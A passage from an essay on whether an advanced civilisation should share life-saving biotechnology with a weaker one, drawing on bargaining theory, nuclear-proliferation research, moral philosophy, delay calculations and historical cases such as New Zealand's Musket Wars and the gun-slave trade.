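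In the bargaining example without growth, the shift is 0.4 and the combined costs are 0.2, so the first condition holds. Suppose the prize and the costs of war recur every year, and the giver values next year's benefits at 95% of this year's. Bas and Coe's formula implies that the giver would prefer war once the recipient's chance of getting the technology exceeded about 5.3% per year.

The model also implies that the leading state may watch its rival and put off war until the rival is close to success, because war is destructive. The rival therefore has a reason to hide its progress, and it may succeed before the leader expects it to. Bas and Coe apply this to the American nuclear monopoly. In June 1946 President Truman wrote a note to himself about getting plenty of atomic bombs and planning to "drop one on Stalin", but he did nothing to stop the Soviet programme, and the Soviet Union tested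 a bomb three years later. Bas and Coe think that the United States held back partly because it expected the Soviets to take much longer. Other accounts emphasise that the United States was unprepared for war or had moral qualms about starting one.

A giver that shares openly at least knows when the shift in power will come, and can partly control its speed. Speed matters because, as *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows, bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting. If a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a single concession would have to shift the chance of victory by at least 0.25 to make war certain. Sharing in smaller steps could make war less likely, but if the steps added up to the same shift in power, the giver would still end up with at most 0.6(1 + *g*).

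### The Hobbesian trap

Fear of a surprise attack could also endanger the giver. In a Hobbesian trap, named after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, two parties both prefer peace, but each considers striking first because it fears that the other will. Each also knows that the other has the same fear, which increases the danger. The trap is also called Schelling's dilemma, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote of a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

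Scholars disagree about whether rational parties would fall into a spiral of fear. Powell argued in 1989 that rational adversaries would not, and Fearon finds it far-fetched that two states that both want peace could not talk their way out of one.

Fearon thinks a different case is harder to escape. Two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, although both prefer peace to a gunfight. Neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot, and they can't build trust through repeated dealings, because a gunslinger who trusts the wrong person once is dead. States are in this position if attacking gives them much better odds than defending. No peaceful division is stable when the advantage of striking first exceeds the combined costs of war. With costs of 0.1 each, this happens if each side wins 65% of the time when it attacks and 35% when it is attacked.

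Sharing biotechnology might create an advantage for whichever side strikes first. Before the transfer, a surprise attack on the giver would be hopeless, but afterwards the recipient might be able to release a germ secretly and cripple the giver before it knew a war had begun. The giver would then also have a reason to strike first, and the recipient would know it.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages cause many wars by themselves. In July 1914, European leaders apparently held extreme views about the value of striking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks such advantages more plausibly reduce the number of deals that both sides would keep, which makes other disputes more likely to end in war.

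Some people have used the trap to explain why nobody has found extraterrestrials, arguing that contact would lead civilisations to destroy each other. Universe Today's *First Contact Could Turn Out Well for Humanity* compares contact to meeting a stranger while lost in the woods. They would do best to find the way out together, but either might decide it is safest to knock the other unconscious. The article reports a 2023 paper by Steven Firth, who considers this the wrong model because it assumes that both sides care only about avoiding the worst outcome. He argues that each would know a good deal about the other, because both evolved in the same physical universe, both must have cooperated to develop technology, and any species that can cross interstellar space has probably overcome serious social and environmental problems. Each side could also see how much it stood to gain from exchanging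 information.

Firth is right that the possible gains belong in the calculation. But the fact that members of a species cooperate with each other is weak evidence about how they treat strangers. The Europeans who conquered the Americas had cooperated well enough to build ships and cross an ocean. The article's better reason for optimism is that first contact would probably be by radio, across many light years. Neither side could attack quickly from that distance, although a giver that sent advanced knowledge might shorten the time before the recipient could attack.

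### Which states have helped others towards the bomb?

Nuclear history gives some evidence of whether governments act on these fears. In *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) studied which states gave others "sensitive nuclear assistance". He counts help with designing or building a weapon, supplying weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, and help with building plants that can produce such material, but not help with ordinary power or research reactors.

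He built a data set covering 1951 to 2000. IGERT's *Understanding Why Nuclear States Provide Sensitive Nuclear Assistance*, a summary from the American research-training programme that supported his work, describes the potential suppliers as the nuclear-armed states and others that had mastered parts of the process of making nuclear fuel. The potential recipients were all the states without nuclear weapons. Kroenig tested statistically which conditions made help more likely, and combined this with case studies. Three conditions mattered:

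- Suppliers were less likely to help a state if they were powerful relative to it. Kroenig measures this by whether the supplier could project force over the recipient, which means being able to fight a ground war on its territory.
- They were more likely to help a state that shared an enemy with them.
- They were less likely to help anybody if they depended on a superpower for protection, because superpowers tried to stop such transfers.

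Economic motives had little influence on whether states supplied nuclear help. Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008) reports that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, were less likely to do so.

In a talk also titled *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig (2010) explains the first finding by what a powerful state loses when a weaker one gets the bomb. The powerful state can no longer invade safely, and its threats to do so become less credible. Regional crises may draw it in, it has to spend money and attention on watching the new nuclear state, and its allies need its protection less. A state that could never have invaded anyway loses very little, and may even benefit if the new bomb restrains a rival stronger than itself. Likewise, in the bargaining example, a giver loses most when the transfer removes a large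 advantage.

France and the United States made opposite choices about sharing nuclear technology with Israel. From 1959 to 1965, France gave Israel sensitive help, including a large reactor, a plant for extracting plutonium and a weapon design (Kroenig 2009, *Importing the Bomb*). Egypt was Israel's enemy and supported the rebellion France was fighting in Algeria. The United States refused Israel's requests and tried to stop the French, according to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*. American intelligence warned in 1963 that a clash in the region might escalate into one between the superpowers.

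The Soviet Union is a hard case for Kroenig's argument because it could project force into China, yet between 1958 and 1960 it supplied key parts for plants to enrich uranium and extract plutonium there. Kroenig explains the help by the two countries' shared enemy, the United States, which Soviet leaders feared would attack China. In a review in *Pacific Affairs*, Leon Sigal calls the Soviet case an exception that Kroenig explains away.

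Sigal's main objection is that there are very few cases of such help, and that Kroenig's narrow definition leaves even fewer. Kroenig excludes American cooperation with Britain and France because they already had the bomb and the help was only with delivery vehicles. Sigal asks how the British and French contributions to the wartime American bomb project fit in. He also thinks the United States opposed proliferation less firmly than Kroenig suggests. For example, it settled for occasional one-day visits to Israel's reactor, and it never put stopping Pakistan's bomb ahead of getting Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

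In a review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, George Michael writes that Kroenig gives too little weight to money as a motive. North Korea seems to have helped Syria mainly for money, and money also kept people working together in the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, which supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea.

There are so few cases that a handful of different judgements about what counts as help could change the statistical results. The pattern still seems good evidence that governments treat the loss of their own military freedom as a serious drawback of sharing. It is much weaker evidence that they are right to do so, or that the transfers made the givers less safe. Whether the help produced weapons is a separate question.

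### Can a stronger neighbour be a safer one?

Critics of the case for refusing reply that a transfer can bring trade as well as change the odds of victory, and that trade makes war more damaging. Suppose the two societies trade so much that each side's losses from fighting would equal 0.2 of the prize instead of 0.1. After the transfer, the recipient could expect only 0.3 from a war. The giver could therefore hold up to 0.7(1 + *g*), and *g* would need to exceed only about 0.43. The combined losses from fighting would also equal the 0.4 shift in power, so the giver would no longer have a reason to attack to prevent the shift.

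A recipient that depends on trade with the giver, for vaccines for example, has a strong reason to keep the peace. This dependence puts the recipient's people at risk, but it also protects the giver. If the giver comes to rely on the recipient's goods too, a recipient that bargains hard can use that reliance against it.

If the giver and the recipient share an enemy, a stronger recipient may help protect the giver's share of whatever is in dispute. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann, 2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, and found that suppliers used them to strengthen their allies, to court the enemies of their enemies and, if the suppliers were democracies, to support other democracies. These governments evidently expected some recipients to be more useful when stronger, but the agreements covered peaceful technology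 and don't show that the expectation was correct.

Friendship seems to reassure governments less when the technology is nuclear weapons. In a later study of great powers between 1945 and 2000, Kroenig compared two explanations of when they oppose proliferation: that they oppose it among enemies but tolerate it among friends, and that they oppose it wherever they could otherwise project military force. He found some support for both, but considerably more for the second. A friendly state may not still be friendly in thirty years, but it may well still have the weapons and the people who know how to make them.

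Gratitude for shared technology can also fade. Parents whose children survive because of a donated vaccine may feel it strongly, but their grandchildren will have grown up with vaccines and may resent the giver for some newer reason. Gratitude would probably last longer if the gift also created continuing ties, such as shared universities or families on both sides of the border.

Refusal may create the hostility that the giver fears. A recipient whose children died of diseases the giver could have cured has a grievance, and it may become powerful without the giver's help. That possibility alone does not make sharing better for a self-interested giver. If the recipient would eventually develop the technology by itself, and the giver would then get the same 0.6(1 + *g*) as if it had shared, refusing only delays that outcome. The giver would still prefer the delay unless *g* exceeded 0.67.

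Sharing is easier to justify if refusing would make the later terms worse. Suppose the recipient has a 5% chance each year of developing the technology alone, and the giver again values next year at 95% of this year. If a resentful recipient would share none of the new wealth, the giver would be left with 0.6. Refusing would then be worth a discounted average of about 0.8 a year to the giver, and sharing would be better once *g* exceeded about 0.34, roughly half the original threshold.

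There is some evidence that estrangement makes the excluded side more dangerous. Michael recounts that Pakistan's leaders felt abandoned by the United States after the Soviet war in Afghanistan, and that sanctions following Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests gave them even less reason to do what the United States wanted. Kroenig believes senior Pakistani officials supported A. Q. Khan's transfers of nuclear technology partly to make trouble for the United States. But the transfers began in 1987, before the Soviet war had ended, so resentment cannot explain all of them.

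Both sceptics and supporters of sharing can cite the Soviet Union's nuclear help to China. The Soviet Union stopped that help in 1960, China tested a bomb in 1964, and by the late 1960s the Soviet government was considering an attack on China's small arsenal. Sceptics would say that the Soviet Union had helped to arm a future enemy. Supporters could answer that withdrawing the help made the enmity worse without preventing the bomb. The two governments were quarrelling about much else, so it is hard to tell how much the help, or its withdrawal, contributed to the enmity.

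## Is it wrong to withhold technology that would save lives?

An advanced civilisation that withholds life-saving technology because it fears losing its lead is protecting itself, and that is little justification to a parent whose child is dying. Whether the refusal is wrong depends on what the civilisation owes the less advanced one. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, because rich countries face much the same question about poor ones.

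### The duty to rescue

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) while nine million refugees from East Bengal, now Bangladesh, lacked food, shelter and medical care. Keeping them alive for a year would have cost about £464 million, but the whole world had given about £65 million. Britain had given less than £15 million, though it had committed more than £275 million to the Concorde airliner.

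Singer assumes that it is bad when people suffer or die from lack of food, medicine or other basic necessities. He adds that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Somebody who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if their clothes get muddy. Singer argues that it makes no moral difference whether the person in need is far away, or whether other people could help but don't. He concludes that giving to famine relief is a duty, although most people think of it as generosity.

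If Singer is right, a giver that could end the recipient's infectious diseases with little sacrifice is in the same position as the passer-by, no matter how far away it is or how many other advanced societies are also doing nothing. He later added that his argument covers long-term development as well as emergency relief, and that we should give whatever type of aid works best. By that standard, the giver might owe the recipient know-how as well as vaccines, since the recipient could keep using the know-how after the shipments stop.

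But Singer's principle doesn't require us to help if doing so would cause something else comparably bad to happen. A civilisation that shares biotechnology risks an epidemic, mostly among other people, while the passer-by at the pond risks only muddy clothes. The pond would be a better comparison if pulling the child out had some chance of bursting a dam above a town. Most people would want the rescuer to go ahead if the chance were one in a billion and to stop if it were one in ten, so we need an estimate of the risk to decide whether the principle requires sharing.

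Singer answered a similar objection to famine relief. Some people held that relief only postponed starvation, because the people it saved would have more children than the land could feed. Singer accepted that population growth was a serious problem, but replied that anyone who held this view of relief had the same duty to prevent starvation and should pay for population control instead. The same reasoning applies to a giver that fears misuse. Its fear is a reason to withhold laboratories, but hardly one to withhold finished vaccines, visiting doctors or advice about sewers.

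### A duty that ends

The American philosopher John Rawls defended a more limited duty. *Global justice without end?* (2005) explains that he rejected any principle for distributing wealth among nations, and proposed instead that well-ordered societies should assist "burdened" ones, which lack the political traditions, know-how or resources to govern themselves decently. The duty ends once a burdened society can manage its own affairs, even if it is still poor. Rawls thought that political culture mattered far more than wealth, and that outsiders had no easy way to change it. He cited Amartya Sen's study of four famines, in which the main problem was that governments failed to distribute the available food. A government could fail to distribute vaccines in the same way.

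An early industrial society might have honest courts and a responsible government and still lose many of its children to disease. On a strict reading of Rawls, such a society is not burdened, and the giver would owe it no further assistance. *Global justice without end?* agrees that the duty to assist should end at some point, but argues that Rawls ends it too early and that assistance should continue until the society respects a right to an adequate standard of living. Whether that standard includes antibiotics depends on what counts as adequate, but a giver that regards them as a basic necessity for its own people could hardly exclude them.

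### Dvorsky and the withheld cure

The futurist George Dvorsky (2007), in *Star Trek's 'Prime Directive' is stupid*, attacks withholding much more bluntly. His main example is "Dear Doctor", an episode of *Enterprise* in which the crew meet the Valakians, who have lost 12 million people to a disease in a year and hope the visitors can help. The ship's doctor finds that the disease is genetic and will make the Valakians extinct in less than 200 years, and he develops a cure. But a second species on the planet, the Menk, is immune and seems to be undergoing an awakening. The doctor persuades the captain that curing the Valakians would interfere with evolution, and the ship leaves without sharing the cure.

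Dvorsky objects that the "natural course" of things is a flattering name for cruel and unconscious processes, and that nobody would refuse to interfere with cystic fibrosis. He thinks favouring one sentient species over another because of its genes is nonsense. He also considers it social Darwinism to require societies to reach the stars unaided or perish. If earlier attempts at uplift went badly, he thinks the Federation should look for better methods.

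He is persuasive about the cure, which the Valakians probably could not turn into a weapon, but less so about uplift in general. He compares the destruction of a neglected society with the "awkward socialization" of an assisted one, but an assisted society can be destroyed too. Improving one's methods by trial and error also means that people suffer from the errors. A giver can learn from a badly run vaccination campaign, but an engineered pandemic might leave no survivors to benefit from the lesson.

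### Does refusing a cure count as letting people die?

An advanced civilisation that has a cheap cure and refuses to supply it lets people die. Many people think that killing is worse than letting die, because the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to help. *Killing and Starving to Death* argues that the two are equally bad. It quotes the philosopher Philippa Foot, who disagreed and thought it nonsense to pretend that only the law distinguishes letting distant people starve from sending them poisoned food.

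Foot seems right that doing harm differs from allowing it, but she also thought there was "surely something wrong with us" for letting people starve, so her view gives little excuse to a giver who withholds a cheap cure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* points out that somebody who does harm and somebody who allows it could each have prevented it. The giver could prevent the harm at almost no cost, has been asked to help, and is the only one with the cure.

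Stopping help that has already begun is more complicated. McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, proposes that withdrawing aid is killing if the aid was already working, complete and self-sustaining, and letting die if it still needed further contributions from the person who withdraws it. On this test, a giver that stops shipping vaccines lets people die, whereas one that bombs a vaccine factory the recipient runs by itself kills them. The test may be too lenient on a giver that encouraged the recipient to rely on shipments and let its own quarantine service decay.

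People sometimes use the distinction to defend withholding, arguing that a giver who shares becomes a cause of whatever follows. But if a microbiologist in the recipient society releases a plague, the giver has only made the killing possible, and its share of the blame depends on what it could foresee. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife is not to blame for a stabbing, unless perhaps the customer had made threats. A giver that equips hundreds of laboratories can predict that somebody will eventually misuse one, even if it does not know who.

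Fasan's rules of metalaw, which Centauri Dreams reproduces, also require whoever damages another race to restore it. A giver could sensibly take this to mean that it should risk only harm it can repair. It could treat the sick and rebuild a city after an outbreak, but if the whole people died, there would be no one left to make amends to.

### Self-determination and a society's own path

The same rules grant every race a right to self-determination. This is a good reason not to impose technology, but a weak one for refusing a request for it. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) describes parents who hope their child will take over the family farm and could legally inject the child with a serum that would guarantee it. They might hold back out of respect for the child's autonomy, because the serum would replace the child's choice with theirs. Refusing antibiotics to a child who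 asked for them would show no such respect. Self-determination therefore counts heavily against a giver that offers vaccines only to people who adopt its religion, and much less against one that provides them without conditions.

A different argument is that a people's own path has value even if they would willingly leave it. Rawls thought it was surely good for people to be attached to their own culture and to take part in its public life, and a society that imported its medicine, then its engineering and schooling, might lose some of that. But that doesn't mean they must follow their path without help. *Xenology*, a study of extraterrestrial civilisations, quotes the anthropologist Magoroh Maruyama against colleagues who thought a culture should be left alone because thousands of years of evolution had made it perfect. He replied that cultures change anyway. Centauri Dreams adds that visitors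 might never be able to tell what "normal and healthy development" was for an alien society. A strict reading of the Prime Directive would allow contact only between civilisations at the same level, and these would almost never meet.

The value of a society's own path matters most when nobody has asked for help. Lifeboat Foundation's *What If the Third World is in Outer Space?* (2014) imagines beings who have mobile phones but live half as long as we do because they lack infrastructure we could supply, and who think their lives are fine. The options range from "civilising" them at any cost to trading with them and not caring how they use the goods. In between, we might leave care packages and send advisers until they could make the contents themselves. We could at least tell them that longer lives are possible. If they then declined help, self-determination would be a strong reason to leave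 them alone, though perhaps a weaker one for their children.

Supporters of restraint also point to the giver's ignorance. The encyclopaedia article *Prime Directive* quotes the *Star Trek* captain Jean-Luc Picard, who says that interfering with a less developed civilisation is "invariably disastrous", however good the intentions. "Invariably" is too strong, since imported vaccines have saved many lives on Earth. A more plausible claim is that a giver can't predict how its technology will change a society it barely knows. But it also can't predict how another century of epidemics would change that society, except that many children would die. The giver's ignorance is a better reason to start with transfers it can stop than to refuse them all.

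### Is it paternalism to say that the recipient isn't ready?

Paternalism means overriding somebody's choice, or working around it, for that person's own good. Whether a refusal is paternalistic therefore depends on whom the giver wants to protect. A pharmacist is being paternalistic if he won't sell a customer strong painkillers for fear that the customer will become addicted, but not if he won't sell him poison because he has threatened his neighbours. In the same way, a civilisation can withhold technology to protect third parties without being paternalistic. The case is mixed when it fears for the recipient's own population. If a government asks for laboratories that could cause an epidemic, most of the people who would die are not the ministers who made the request.

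Haley's rule that we should treat others as they wish to be treated allows little paternalism. Bohlander notes in *Metalaw* that the early writers based this rule on full equality between humans and extraterrestrials. If the recipient is the giver's equal, its request has some weight even when the giver thinks the request is foolish.

Refusing to help is milder than using force. Singer argues in his postscript that donors do not coerce a country by withholding aid that its policies would make useless, because they have no duty to give such aid and the country does not have to accept their terms. That seems right in principle, but a society whose children are dying may have no real choice about the terms, and the donor may be wrong about which policies are needed. Singer thought there was a serious case for refusing aid to countries that took no steps to slow their population growth. Rawls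 later pointed to the Indian state of Kerala, where births per woman fell from 3.0 in 1979 to 1.8 in 1991 after women gained education, property and a part in politics, without any coercion. A donor that made aid to Kerala conditional on strict limits on family size would have demanded the wrong policy.

An advanced civilisation can also easily call another unready without ever saying what would change its judgement, as colonial governments did for generations when their subjects asked for self-government. A sincere giver should be able to say what readiness requires, such as a working disease register and laboratory inspectors whom the government cannot dismiss, and should help the recipient meet those conditions. If it names no conditions, or adds new ones whenever the recipient meets the old ones, it is simply refusing to share the technology.

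### Who can consent?

A government can agree to ordinary trade for its people, but it is less clear that it can agree to a transfer that might kill a large share of them, especially if it does not answer to them. In "Dear Doctor", an extreme case, the Valakians want a cure that may affect the future of the Menk, and according to Dvorsky, nobody asks the Menk what they want.

The giver could insist on hearing from more people, including the opposition, the provinces and the neighbouring states. Rawls thought that even a society without elections should consult its various groups, and that a body representing women's fundamental interests should have a majority of women. But the giver can't let everybody have a veto, because somebody will object to any transfer. A refusal also lacks the consent of some of the people it affects, such as the parents of sick children.

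Consent is much easier to get for products than for know-how. A family can accept or decline a vaccine, and accepting it puts hardly anybody else at risk. But know-how that enables 200 laboratories in a country to make new diseases puts everyone there at risk, including people who never agreed to it.

People may be able to give informed consent to a technology they don't understand. Patients often agree to heart surgery without knowing how surgeons do it, because they need to know only what the operation is likely to do to them. Likewise, a minister who has never heard of a gene can understand a 2% chance that a disease from the country's own laboratories will kill half its people. But the giver may not be able to state such odds honestly, or predict what the society will be like in fifty years. It can admit this and offer the technology in stages, so that the recipient sees what one transfer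 has done before asking for the next.

### What does waiting cost?

Much of the case for restraint supports delay rather than permanent refusal, and the lives lost to delay can be roughly estimated. Suppose that sharing now would save 5 million lives a year in a population of 8 billion. Waiting ten years would then mean 50 million more deaths, or 0.625% of the population. A 0.625% chance of killing everybody has the same expected number of deaths. If present lives are all that count, the giver should wait only if waiting lowers the chance of killing everybody by more than 0.625 percentage points. Lowering it from 2% to 1% would justify the wait, but lowering it from 1% to 0.5% would not.

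The threshold moves if the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Risk that a ten-year wait must remove |
|---|---|
| The original example | 0.63 percentage points |
| The catastrophe would kill only half the population | 1.25 points |
| The recipient would invent the technology itself after five years | 0.31 points |
| The giver ships vaccines meanwhile, which prevent four-fifths of the deaths | 0.13 points |

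The last row is the most useful for the biotechnology case. A giver that supplies products but withholds the know-how does far less harm by being cautious, so its caution is much easier to defend.

The giver can also decide one year at a time. Each year of waiting means 5 million deaths from disease, as many as would be expected from about 0.06 percentage points of catastrophe risk. Suppose this risk starts at 2%, and inspectors and hospitals remove a fifth of what remains each year. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by 0.4 points, the ninth by 0.067 and the tenth by only 0.054, so the giver should share after nine years. By then 45 million people have died of disease, but the expected number of deaths from catastrophe has fallen by about 139 million.

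Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, does a similar calculation for AI far more capable than humans, counting only people now alive. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. If success raised average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, building it at once would be better than never building it, as long as the chance of killing everyone was below about 97%. The acceptable risk is this high because he assumes such a large benefit. If a technology raised average remaining life only from 40 years to 42, the same formula would justify a risk of at most about 5%.

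Bostrom finds that the best delay is longest when waiting improves the technology's safety fairly slowly. If safety improves very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves, waiting usually gains little. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom finds Bostrom's case for hurrying abhorrent in present circumstances.

These calculations assume that the giver knows the risk to within a fraction of a percentage point, which it almost certainly doesn't. They also treat 50 million certain deaths as no worse than a small chance of 8 billion. Someone who thinks the end of a people is worse than the sum of its deaths would accept a longer wait.

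### Counting the people who would come later

A catastrophe that killed everybody would also prevent all later generations from being born. If those lives count as much as present ones, a much smaller risk of catastrophe would justify a ten-year wait.

| Future lives lost in a catastrophe | Risk that a ten-year wait must remove |
|---|---|
| None counted | 0.63 percentage points |
| 100 billion | 0.046 points |
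| 1 trillion | 0.005 points |

Bostrom (2003) takes this reasoning much further in *Astronomical Waste*. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay in settling them would lose only a small part of what a civilisation could achieve, whereas extinction would lose all of it. He concludes that, for a utilitarian who wants the greatest total well-being, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. But he thinks people who care only about those who exist now, or who will exist anyway, have to balance speed against safety.

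Critics distrust the step partly because it could excuse great harm. With a trillion future lives at stake, a giver could justify letting 50 million people die by guessing that waiting would remove a hundredth of a percentage point of risk, and nobody could check the guess. A large enough imagined future would justify almost any delay. Haggstrom has written that he feels extremely uneasy at the thought of politicians taking an older argument of Bostrom's literally as a guide to policy.

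*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the narrower objection that the astronomical numbers apply only if a catastrophe destroys the whole future. If AI systems killed humanity and took its place, that would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive, but it need not prevent all future lives. The same objection applies between worlds. If a plague wiped out the recipient, the giver could perhaps still fill the same planets with its own descendants. Someone who cares only about the total number of good lives might then see little long-term loss, and many people will take that as a reason to doubt this way of counting.

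Waiting can also be dangerous, because a temporary delay may become permanent. Bostrom's 2024 paper distinguishes between a pause in AI development that a developer chooses to check its safety measures and one that institutions enforce worldwide. The enforced pause is more likely to become permanent, because opinion may harden and the enforcers may want to keep their powers. An advanced civilisation that set up a ministry to run a ten-year embargo could have the same trouble ending it.

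### What if the giver is somebody else's junior?

The giver may itself be weak compared with others. In a 2024 draft paper mainly about what kind of superintelligent AI humanity should build, Bostrom proposes that there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning the beings whose preferences prevail at the largest scale. They might be civilisations that span galaxies, superintelligent machines, the operators of a simulation we live in, or a god. One of his reasons is that the universe may be infinite, in which case it would contain infinitely many very advanced civilisations.

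Bostrom suggests that the host may have norms, and that a junior civilisation would have both prudential and moral reasons to respect them. A guest follows house rules even if they seem odd, and a passenger in a shared sleeping compartment leaves the window open if everyone else wants it open, even if he is strong enough to shut it. A host that knows far more than we do about nearly everything may also know more about right and wrong. Bostrom therefore recommends humility, deference and goodwill.

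In an earlier draft, *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022), Bostrom guesses that the highest norms might have a simple summary, such as "Gentle nurturing benevolence for Earthly things, and humility before the Higher things." His example is saving a bumblebee that strays into the house, a small act of cooperation with the unknown that doesn't require devoting one's life to insects. He thinks cooperation on a cosmic scale deserves some investment if it has even a small chance of working.

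This gives a giver some reason to be kind to those below it, since it would want kindness from those above. For a society centuries ahead, ending the recipient's infectious diseases would be only a small sacrifice. Humility also gives the giver reason to doubt that it knows what is best for the recipient, whether it plans to remake the recipient's society or to let its people die for the sake of their development.

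But Bostrom leaves open whether kindness means sharing with weaker beings or leaving them alone. He says a host might hold back to give them room for free choice. If that is the norm, a giver that imitated its superiors would hold back too. A host might also want dangerous newcomers kept away from powerful technology. Centauri Dreams quotes the aerospace engineer Giancarlo Genta, who thinks older species have probably already made rules for such relationships, but we don't know what any such rules are.

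Bostrom also raises the worry that the powerful will make norms that neglect the weak. He replies that norms protecting the weak can still arise, for instance through altruism or a faction's need for allies, and that a higher morality may require some care for the weak. These replies show that a kind host is possible, but not that it is likely. He lists "paying it forward" among the ideas that need more work. It might mean helping those below you because somebody above has helped you.

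## What happened when stronger societies shared tools, weapons and medicine, or kept their distance?

Captain Picard calls interference "invariably disastrous" on fictional planets, and people often say the same about Earth. For centuries, stronger societies have sold or given their technology to weaker ones, or forced it on them, and have occasionally stayed away on purpose. Some of these transfers led to war and slavery, while others saved many millions of lives. It is often hard to tell how much the technology contributed, because it usually arrived with settlers, traders, missionaries and germs.

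### Muskets in New Zealand

European traders and whalers brought muskets to New Zealand early in the nineteenth century. They mostly wanted provisions, so Māori tribes traded pigs and potatoes for the guns. The tribes then fought a series of wars, mostly between 1818 and 1840. Te Ara's *The musket-wars period*, an entry in the New Zealand government's encyclopaedia, estimates around 20,000 deaths from direct and indirect causes, but adds that nobody knows the number. NZHistory, another government site, puts the population at perhaps 100,000, so the deaths may have equalled a fifth of it. Many other people became slaves or refugees.

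Muskets did not guarantee victory. In about 1807, at Moremonui, Ngāti Whātua warriors with traditional weapons ambushed and defeated Ngāpuhi, who had muskets. The balance seems to have changed after the Ngāpuhi leader Hongi Hika visited England. On his way home in 1821 he picked up several hundred muskets in Sydney, and his men learned to fire them in volleys that could kill at a hundred metres. *The Musket Wars*, a programme from New Zealand's public broadcaster RNZ, notes that some historians doubt that muskets explain his victories, because the guns were so unreliable and inaccurate.

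Potatoes also made the wars larger. Ritual required men to grow kūmara, the sweet potato Māori already had, so men could fight only in summer. Women and slaves could grow the new European potatoes, which also produced more food per hectare. The surplus fed war parties on much longer journeys and was traded for more muskets. A society that screened its exports for danger would probably have blocked the muskets but allowed the potatoes.

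The wars also reached people who had taken no part in the arms trade. In 1835 two tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, invaded the Chatham Islands, far to the east, and conquered the Moriori (Keane, *Musket wars*). According to tradition, the Moriori had given up war centuries earlier.

Māori tribes had fought each other long before they had guns, but muskets and potatoes together probably made the wars much deadlier and more widespread. The worst harm seems to have come while some tribes had many guns and others had few. Easy victories became rarer once most tribes had muskets and had redesigned their fortified villages to withstand them. According to Te Ara, disease did much more damage to the Māori population in the following decades than the wars had.

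### Guns and the Atlantic slave trade

In the eighteenth century, British merchants seeking profit shipped guns and gunpowder to West Africa, along with cloth, iron and rum, and exchanged them for enslaved people. The Atlantic slave trade as a whole carried away more than 12 million people. Historians still disagree about whether European weapons caused some of the enslavement or whether African rulers would have fought the same wars without them.

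Whatley (2017), in *The gun-slave hypothesis and the 18th century British slave trade*, describes how guns and slavery could have reinforced each other. Guns made it easier to capture people and march them to the coast, and the captors sold them for more guns. Neighbouring peoples then needed guns for protection, but slaves were the only thing they had that European traders wanted in large numbers, so even people who only wanted to defend themselves had a reason to raid others. In 1730 the Dutch official in charge of Elmina Castle, in what is now Ghana, reported that European guns and powder had caused "terrible wars" among local rulers, who sold their prisoners and then attacked each other again for the profits.

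Other historians give more weight to African politics. Philip Curtin argued that many captives were a by-product of wars that rulers fought for political reasons. John Thornton thinks that African states bought more guns because they were building larger armies, and that the supply of European weapons did not provoke more war.

Whatley tested the question with British customs records and a database of slave voyages for 1699 to 1807. Gunpowder shipments and slave exports had a correlation of 0.80, but almost any two quantities that grow for a century will be correlated. He therefore looked at years when powder shipments were above their usual long-run level relative to the rest of the trade, and found that slave exports tended to rise the following year. When slave exports rose, powder shipments also kept growing for another two or three years, as a cycle would predict.

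He also looked for changes in the powder supply that had nothing to do with Africa. The British government bought huge amounts of powder in wartime, and when a war ended the makers had spare capacity and could supply Africa cheaply. Using this spare capacity to isolate the effect of powder, he found that 1% more powder led to about 0.18% more slave exports a year later. His abstract model of the whole cycle gives a larger effect over five years. He describes this as a 50% increase in slave exports for each 1% more powder, but his other estimates suggest he means about 0.5%.

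The statistics are suggestive but not conclusive. Whatley's main estimate of the effect of extra powder narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. He repeated the analysis with 17 other goods in place of gunpowder, and most showed no such effect. Wrought iron did, perhaps because the customs category included guns, but so did glass and one class of textiles, which are not used to capture slaves. Peace also reopened the sea lanes, which could have increased the slave trade even without more gunpowder. Partly for this reason, Whatley decided against using war itself to isolate the effect of powder, but the spare capacity he used instead also rose and fell with war.

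It still seems likely that a cycle of guns and slaves operated in some regions. Asante, a kingdom in what is now Ghana, won its independence from neighbouring Denkyira in 1701, partly by getting European firearms and cutting off Denkyira's supply. It expanded for the next half-century, and controlled its weaker northern territories by banning the flow of weapons to them.

### Steel axes in northern Australia

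Unlike the musket sellers and slave traders, the missionaries who gave steel axes to the Yir Yoront, an Aboriginal people of northern Queensland, were trying to help. An axe is also much less dangerous than a gun. The American anthropologist Lauriston Sharp, who worked in the area from 1933 to 1935, described the results in a 1952 paper, reprinted as *Steel Axes for Stone-Age Australians* (1960).

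Yir Yoront men had made and owned the stone axes, and got the stone from distant quarries through trading partners they met at festivals. Women and young people had to borrow an axe from an older man. The missions gave steel axes to women and young men as well, so an older man might have to borrow one from his wife. People no longer needed trading partners for stone, so they had less reason to attend the festivals.

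Sharp thought the damage would go much further, writing that the steel axe was "hacking at the supports of the entire cultural system". The Yir Yoront's ancestral myths connected each clan with its land and with particular animals, objects and activities. He argued that people would abandon these myths because the myths could not account for the flood of European goods.

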